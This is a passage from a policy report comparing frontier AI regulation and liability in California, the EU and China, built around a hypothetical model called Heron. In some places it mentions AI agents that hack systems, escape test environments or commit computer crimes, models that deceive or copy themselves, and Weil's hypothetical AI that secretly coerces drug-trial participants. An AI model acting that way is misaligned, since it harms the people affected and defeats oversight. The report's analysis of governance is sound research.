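California sued OpenAI over the break-in that November, in the biggest AI safety case the state had brought. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than the state's new AI law.

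Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, are more sympathetic to SB 53. They see it as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology is still changing too fast for firm rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. If the aim is to gather evidence, a small fine and a loose standard matter less. But Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both gaps concern the government's ability to verify what companies say. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries but no power to inspect a model.

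In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia already had comparable laws, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California's two laws do not yet require frontier developers to hire these auditors.

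In November the state published recommendations, not yet binding, that would go much further. The plan in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Heron's developer would then face something close to the administrative control that proponents of the rival claim admire in China.

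### The White House accord and the fight over state law

President Trump took the opposite approach. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of oversight that it describes for companies training and deploying frontier models:

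1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems it should not touch;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

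On paper, the accord covers more of Heron's life cycle than SB 53 does, since it starts during training and includes an outside audit. But it creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

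The accord could still gain some legal force through California's SB 53. If Heron's developer wrote the four layers into its published framework and then skipped the outside audit, it would break that law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to leave the layers out.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the federal government has spent more effort on stopping state rules than on writing its own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Then, in December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework.

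A president can't repeal a state law by executive order; Congress has to override it or a court has to strike it down. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June, states were regulating AI more and more despite Trump's warning, while Congress had stalled. In August, KPMG still thought it unclear whether the administration would challenge the three frontier laws.

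Some supporters of federal override also don't object to all regulation. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, that such a law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The patchwork is rather small so far for frontier developers, because the three state laws use the same thresholds and most of the same definitions. The strongest case for a federal law is that the federal government has more expertise and access to secret intelligence. Whether such a law would make Heron safer depends on whether Congress replaced the state duties with stronger ones or only removed them.

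### Heron in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models from any country once a company offers them on the European market. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, are presumed to pose this risk, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, as the think tank Third Way explains. Heron's training used 20 times the EU threshold.

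The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because Heron poses systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. As in California, the developer does not need approval to release the model.

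These duties are binding but brief, and the details are in a Code of Practice that outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the act, and one that doesn't must show this another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires them to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report around the time of launch and to report incidents by set deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

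By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Mistral signed the code, which may partly explain why it came last in the safety index. The code requires developers to give their framework to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce risk. A company could therefore comply without publishing anything for outside graders to assess. This would not explain, though, why Mistral's leaders play down frontier risk.

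The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer the limit would be about $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

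The Commission has had these powers for four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them, though Bloomberg reported in December that it planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. One weakness is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The EU therefore has much less to enforce than California while Heron is still inside the company, where engineers may be using it to build its successor.

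### Heron in China

The Hangzhou company can't lawfully offer Heron to the Chinese public until the national regulator approves it, a requirement with no equivalent in California or the EU. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a developer whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers any popular chatbot. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which runs further tests before the national office decides.

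The filing mostly tests what the model writes. The regulator relies on a 2024 technical standard that became a national standard in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a 1,000-question sample. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

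The second refusal test is sensible, because without it a developer could pass by making the model refuse everything. But the 31 risks don't explicitly include help with biological weapons, hacking or escape from human control. The 2024 version did advise developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test for either.

Chinese companies filter their training data and train their models to avoid forbidden subjects because they can't launch otherwise. This is strong evidence that rules that apply before release can change a developer's conduct. A government that can make every chatbot in the country avoid the Tiananmen massacre could probably also make developers test for dangerous capabilities, but so far China has used the filing mainly for other purposes.

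The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so Heron would need no filing if only the company's own engineers used it or if the company offered it only abroad. An app that merely connects to a filed model goes through a lighter registration. Because the filing applies to a service and not to a set of weights, it is a poor tool for controlling what happens after a company posts the weights online.

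Other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data, set the penalties. If those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend the service. Suspension could cost a consumer company far more than an American fine.

The government addresses loss of control mostly through guidance. AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, carries no penalties, and neither did the two earlier versions. But guidance in China can quickly become binding in practice. The filing standard is officially "recommended", yet developers have to meet it because the regulator uses it to judge their applications. If the regulator added tests for loss of control to the filing, parts of Framework 3.0 could become compulsory without a new law.

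If the planned AI law does cover the technology's whole life cycle, it could regulate training and internal use, which the filing leaves out. How much it improves frontier safety will depend on whether it requires tests for dangerous capabilities or only applies content controls earlier.

The table compares what binding rules require of the developer at each stage. It leaves out the White House accord, the EU's Code of Practice and Framework 3.0, which are not binding.

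| Stage | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Published safety framework | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of the threshold | Checks on training data, if a public service will follow |
| Internal use | Risk summaries to the state, usually quarterly | Few duties until the model reaches the market | No filing |
| Launch | Transparency report | Documentation, evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | Security assessment and filing |
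| Official approval needed | No | No | Yes, for public services |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | Suspension of the service |

### How far the rules reach abroad

A developer's home country matters less if the jurisdictions where it sells its models do most of the regulating, and a good deal of the evidence suggests that they do. The EU's duties are the same for a company in San Francisco, Hangzhou or Paris, except that a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a voluntary governance framework designed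 to fit the three American state laws.

SB 53 has no nationality test either. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it covers a Chinese company that posts open weights as well as an American one that sells subscriptions. Its geographic reach is less certain. KPMG lists all three state laws as applying to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, but SB 53 contains no such clause, and California courts generally presume that state law does not govern conduct entirely outside the state. The courts would probably be reluctant to demand summaries of how a company in Hangzhou uses a model in its own offices.

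The thresholds can also exempt foreign models. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one, although V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time. Later Chinese models may well have exceeded one or both thresholds. But a rule based on computing power will tend to miss developers who achieve a lot with little of it, and American chip controls push Chinese companies to do this.

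These rules can also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. The EU can shut a foreign company that disobeys out of a rich market, which is a serious threat to OpenAI or Google but a much weaker one to a company that earns little in Europe, especially if it has already released its weights. California's attorney general could sue a Chinese developer, but might struggle to collect a fine if the developer has no assets in the United States.

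Developers can also respond to a market's rules by withholding models from it. Frontier companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all, according to the research group GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026). Where regulation was the cause, it changed the companies' conduct but did not necessarily make the models safer. If Heron were withheld from Germany, it would be just as dangerous in San Francisco, and its agents could still attack computers in Germany.

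China's filing requirement applies in principle to foreign services, since the regulator can have non-compliant ones blocked. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so the requirement doesn't constrain them.

The jurisdiction where a model is sold therefore has a lot of influence at launch, when it can obtain documents, tests and incident reports from companies that want customers there. It has much less influence while a developer trains a model and uses it internally. The home jurisdiction matters most during those stages, which is when loss of control may first appear. California has a modest advantage over China here, because its law at least requires companies to report on internal use.

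### Who can change the rules

California's current law, SB 53, followed an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that would have required leading developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed the earlier bill, eight members of Congress from California wrote that its concerns were "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 left out both requirements, and it lost further provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

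Similarly, New York legislators passed a requirement for independent audits, but it was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement despite a fierce lobbying campaign, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

Wiener's first bill would have started audits in January 2026. The first compulsory audits will now start two years later, in Illinois in January 2028. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between those dates. Under the bill, an auditor would have had the right to examine OpenAI's test environment, though nobody can know whether the auditor would have noticed its weaknesses.

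Companies can also influence regulators without lobbying, because they hold much of the technical knowledge that regulators need and the same small group of experts moves between companies and regulators. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Elections can undo rules even faster, as happened to the October 2023 order on safety tests. A single act of Congress could override all three state laws. SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own only if that standard requires equally rigorous audits, but a federal statute forbidding states to regulate frontier models would override that condition.

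The same openness has also allowed a push to strengthen the rules. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had fought the stricter bill two years earlier. The November recommendations would bring back outside audits and emergency shutdown. If the legislature adopts them, California will have corrected its mistake in about three years, which is quick for a democracy but slow given how fast AI develops.

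Chinese rules can change faster, and in either direction. The government issued three versions of its safety framework in about two years, without a vote. An AI law appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, was left out in 2025 and is now back. Officials could tighten the filing requirement next month if a Chinese model caused a serious accident, or relax it if they decided it was making companies less competitive with America's.

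Chinese regulators do consult to some extent. They published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023 and invited comments. The final version, released three months later, was softer. It exempted models that the public can't use, dropped a specific scale of fines, and replaced a duty to guarantee accurate training data with a duty to take steps to improve it. Chinese companies presumably influenced these changes, but there is much less public record of who asked for what than in the United States. American lobbying looks worse partly because reporters and legislators were free to describe it.

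## Lawsuits and liability after harm

California's SB 53 and China's filing procedure require a developer to take certain steps before it releases a model. Liability law mostly lets the developer decide which precautions to take, but makes it pay if somebody gets hurt. In theory, a company that expects to pay for harm will spend money on preventing it until further precautions cost more than they save in damages, without any official having to write a safety standard.

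The amount it expects to pay is a product of three numbers:

*expected payment = probability of harm × probability of being held liable × the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets*

The third number is capped because nobody can collect more than the developer owns. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, its developer has assets of $100 billion, and a court would hold the developer liable half the time. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion. The expected payment is 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $50 million, so the developer bears 5 percent of the expected harm. That share is the same however likely the catastrophe is, and it would rise only to 10 percent if courts always held the developer liable.

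### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court says it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up activities they should avoid. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

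Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a $40 million safeguard would halve the chance of a Heron catastrophe, reducing expected harm to the world by $500 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard would cut the developer's expected payment by only $25 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, it could eliminate the full $50 million expected payment, because a careful developer owes nothing, and the developer would then buy it. If the safeguard cost $60 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule.

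That advantage depends on courts knowing what reasonable care looks like. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability because negligence would only push developers to adopt well-established safety practices, and nobody yet has practices that make very capable AI safe. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new ones. Negligence therefore seems to give developers a stronger incentive to take known precautions, while strict liability seems better at getting them to find new ones.

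The first remedy usually proposed for the judgment-proof problem is compulsory insurance, which makes the developer pay a premium for the whole risk, including the part it could never cover itself. But in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell warns that insurance improves care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and otherwise weakens it. An AI insurer would have to judge whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities were any good, which outside experts already find difficult. Weil would require cover that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer that could neither convince an underwriter nor raise the capital to insure itself couldn't deploy. In the Heron catastrophe, the policy would have to cover a gap of $900 billion, which no insurer could pay.

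Weil's own solution is punitive damages, or payments beyond the victim's loss. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, so courts should charge for those risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and secretly deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, and each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

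The award would be 200 times the actual harm. American courts are wary of punitive damages at even ten times the harm, and they normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges. The award also depends heavily on a risk that no jury could estimate with much confidence. If the risk is put at 0.02 percent, the punitive award falls to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risks before any system has failed. That is a fair answer, though a regulator can revise a bad guess more easily than an appeal court can. The closest real example of the near miss he describes may be the break-in at Hugging Face. California is suing OpenAI over it under much older legal theories.

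The remaining option is to set rules that companies must follow before release. These rules work even against a company with no assets, if the regulator knows what to require. Shavell adds that a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it may engage in too much risky activity.

### The chatbot death suits

Families of chatbot users have brought many of the best-known American cases. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI. Character Technologies is not a frontier developer, but Garcia also sued Google, where its founders had moved. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit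 With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the defendants settled with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family, but it produces no appeal court ruling for later courts to follow.

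In the first such suit against a frontier developer, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine alleged in August 2025 that ChatGPT had isolated their 16-year-old son Adam from his family and coached him towards suicide. Other suits followed, and California's courts combined many of them into a single proceeding in San Francisco. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, explains that the proceeding concerns GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using at the time. In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months earlier, so any ruling will be about a product that the company has already replaced several times.

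The plaintiffs face two legal obstacles. The first is showing that a chatbot counts as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a commentary in a University of Minnesota law journal, says that strict liability applies to defective products and that courts have typically treated software as a service. The judge in Garcia's case was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but no higher court reviewed her decision. The second obstacle is proving causation. A jury would have to decide whether a troubled person would have died, or killed, without the chatbot, and the answer will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

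The number of suits keeps growing. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In one week of October, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and other users by telling them its products were safe when they were not. The states also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count is unusual because it brings the control of AI systems, a central frontier risk, into a consumer case.

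Lawsuits over violence depend on what the company knew. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the company answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to use over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months earlier but did not tell the police, and she opened another. Developers therefore have a reason not to monitor users closely, since plaintiffs can use what a developer learns against it, and a developer that doesn't monitor can more plausibly claim ignorance. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what a careful company would have found.

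### What the suits revealed and what changed

In the death cases, discovery of the other side's documents has so far revealed little to the public about how developers make safety decisions, although it is supposed to be the great advantage of American litigation. Garcia's case settled, and the San Francisco proceeding is at an early stage.

The Tumbler Ridge suits have gone furthest. OpenAI refused to give the killer's chat history to the government of British Columbia, which then sued in California (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The company also challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the chat logs unsealed over OpenAI's objections, but kept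 passages about making weapons sealed. She found that a "blanket" request for secrecy was "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). This is good evidence that a home jurisdiction has powers that a market jurisdiction lacks, since a Canadian province had to go to an American court to get what it wanted from an American company.

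Lawsuits about other subjects have revealed more about how OpenAI works internally. In Elon Musk's case against the company, lawyers questioned its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, under oath about a long memo accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of persistent lying. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* that the court in a copyright case unsealed messages in which OpenAI and Microsoft employees warned that their products could replace journalism. The same dispute shows how a defendant might resist disclosure. News publishers have asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

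The products have changed more than the law has. In autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia sued and before any settlement, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, even though its app consists of such conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. After Tumbler Ridge, it promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to refer threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

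These changes can't be attributed to lawsuits alone, because reporters, parents and politicians were also pressing the companies. But the timing fits the theory that companies respond to expected payments long before a verdict. All of the changes concern young, distressed or violent users. There is no sign that the lawsuits over deaths led any developer to test more carefully for loss of control.

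### Liability to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public can also owe money to its shareholders if it misleads them about safety. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta have long faced this liability, and other developers are preparing to go public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the offering document contained a materially false statement, and an honest mistake is not a defense for the company. For later statements, investors must generally show that executives misled them knowingly or recklessly.

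Suppose Heron's developer told investors that an outside evaluator had tested every model before release, when none had tested Heron. If the truth came out after an accident and the share price fell, investors could recover some of their losses without proving that the lack of testing caused the accident. In that respect, their claims are much easier to bring than a victim's. They can also be very large, because the losses scale with the value of the whole company.

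Boeing's settlements after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, suggest what AI developers might face. The company paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the securities regulator's charge that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Shareholders also sued on the company's behalf, accusing the directors of neglecting safety oversight. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle that suit, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman for employees' concerns. A similar settlement at an AI developer could change who learns about a failed test.

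However, investor suits punish false statements, so a dangerous company can avoid them by being frank about the danger. A developer is quite well protected if its offering document warns that its models might escape its control. Judges also tend to dismiss suits over vague claims about taking safety seriously, since no sensible investor relies on such claims. Lawyers will therefore steer a developer towards general promises and long lists of risks, and away from specific commitments that outsiders could check.

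### The European Union's new directive

Under the law as written, a European plaintiff will soon have an easier case than an American one. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data.

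The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove claims involving complicated models. If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. The disclosure power is narrower than American discovery, but it is one that many European courts have used sparingly.

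As long as a developer still controls a model, for instance through updates, it remains responsible for defects that appear after launch. If the developer is based outside the EU, the victim can often claim from an importer or the developer's European representative. A parent in Lyon might therefore recover damages for harm caused by a Chinese chatbot without suing in China. Software supplied free and outside any commercial activity is exempt, which will protect some open-weight models, although a company that builds one into a paid product is liable for defects in that product.

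The directive has two gaps that matter for frontier risk. First, only individuals can claim, and damage to property used solely for business doesn't count, so a company couldn't claim if a rogue agent wrecked its servers. Second, developers have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can remove this defence. Developers will probably use it frequently, because they often can't predict what a new model will do.

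The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have closed part of the first gap. It covered fault-based claims, including those by businesses, and would have let courts presume a causal link where a developer had broken certain duties, such as those in the AI Act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company harmed by a breach of the AI Act now has to rely on the ordinary liability law of whichever member state it sues in.

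### What a plaintiff can win in China

Chinese law also lets people sue AI companies. The Civil Code of 2021 makes anyone who wrongfully and carelessly harms another person liable, protects a person's likeness, voice and reputation, and imposes strict liability for defective products. Courts have applied these rules to generative AI several times, mostly over intellectual property and personal rights:

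- In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI image service had infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and ordered the company to stop its service from producing such images.
- In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) after companies had used an AI copy of her voice.
- In a case that became public in January 2026, a man sued over false information that a chatbot had given him about a university. The chatbot had even promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim for 9,999 yuan.

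The Hangzhou ruling matters most for safety. The court decided that a chatbot is a service, not a product, so the plaintiff had to prove fault. It found no fault because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. It also said that providers have a stricter duty over content that the law forbids. A Chinese developer therefore faces more liability for a banned answer than for a wrong one. The filing process has a similar emphasis, with more thorough tests for forbidden subjects than for dangerous capabilities. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and judges might be stricter in a case involving a death.

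Even then, the money would be modest. Chinese courts usually calculate compensation for a death as 20 times the average annual income of city residents. At the 2024 national average of about 54,000 yuan, that comes to 1.08 million yuan, or roughly $150,000, plus funeral costs and a usually small sum for distress. A plaintiff has no equivalent of American discovery and can seldom join thousands of others in one suit. Someone suing a company that the government favours might realistically hope for a small payment, an apology or a new filter, and the court might refuse to accept a politically sensitive case at all. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI in California over medication advice that they say ChatGPT gave her before her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They had to sue there because OpenAI is an American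 company, but doing so also gives them American discovery and an American jury.

The state can bring stronger cases. Prosecutors may sue in the public interest over consumer safety, personal data and child protection. In 2021, prosecutors in Hangzhou settled with a short-video company over its handling of children's data, and the company paid 1.5 million yuan and changed its app. Later that year, prosecutors in Beijing announced a case against Tencent over WeChat's youth mode, so even the biggest companies can be sued. But prosecutors answer to the Party, which wants Chinese AI to succeed, and they choose which harms to pursue.

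Shavell lists criminal punishment among the remedies for defendants with too few assets to pay damages, and China has shown that it is willing to use it on people who build AI. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for obscenity because users had sexually explicit conversations with its chatbots. The developers appealed.

Stock market listings add a little outside pressure. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were already listed there. Listed companies must describe material risks when they sell shares and afterwards disclose price-sensitive information as soon as reasonably practicable. A serious escape by one of Z.ai's models would probably count as price-sensitive. A company that hides such news can be fined up to HK$8 million (about $1 million), and the regulator can ask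 a court to make it compensate investors. However, Hong Kong has no American-style class actions, and its regulator can't easily collect evidence on the mainland. Alibaba also has shares in New York, where in 2024 it agreed to pay $433.5 million to investors who said it had misled them about its business practices.

### Which harms liability reaches

Liability works best on harms that happen often, to identifiable people, in a way that leaves a record. Harm from a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager meets these conditions. The family knows whom to sue, the logs show what the chatbot wrote, and the damages are far below OpenAI's assets, so the cap in the formula has no effect. If OpenAI loses half of such cases, it bears about half of the harm, ten times the share that Heron's developer bears of its catastrophe. A company that is sued repeatedly can also estimate what the next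 suit will cost.

Liability gives developers much less reason to take care when nobody can trace the harm. A model that helps spread falsehoods during an election may hurt millions of people slightly, and none of them has a claim worth bringing. Weil gives another example in *The limits of liability* (2024), in which a developer publishes details that help its competitors catch up, the leading developers respond by cutting corners, and one of them causes an accident. No court would hold the first developer responsible. Liability may even discourage restraint, since subscribers have sued several developers, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by supporting a slowdown in AI.

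National borders also weaken liability. Private plaintiffs would have as much trouble as California collecting from a developer with no American assets, and strong liability in one country gives developers a reason to work in another. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

Rare, enormous harms remain the hardest for liability law to prevent. Punitive damages for near misses would help only if smaller accidents come before catastrophes, and Weil concedes that some catastrophes may come without them. He also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent the smaller accidents might do little to prevent the larger ones. The changes since 2024 illustrate this second concern. Parental controls and a ban on teenage users may save lives, but they would not stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment.

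## Journalism and public disclosure

People usually can't sue until somebody is hurt. A reporter can expose a dangerous practice earlier, without proving that it broke a law. Newspapers can't fine a developer, so any sanction has to come from readers, such as customers who cancel their AI subscriptions, engineers who take jobs elsewhere, investors who sell their shares and officials who open inquiries.

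In *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* (陈, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about why China argues so much less than America over AI doom, the analyst Li Yong points out that the people who understand the risks best work inside AI companies. American regulators therefore need whistleblowers, reporters, outside testers, congressional questions and court evidence to learn what companies would rather not reveal.

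### Three stories that changed something and one that didn't

In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved these rules, but the company deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. A senator opened an inquiry the day after the story appeared, and two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. Reuters' role is unusually clear here because Meta made the first correction before any official had acted.

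Google's case is closer to frontier safety. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, although it had promised governments that it would publish such information. TechCrunch and Fortune reported the omission in early April. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short one in mid-April, two months before general availability, and outside experts said it lacked detail. The news coverage probably led Google to publish the card sooner, but there is no sign that it improved the company's testing.

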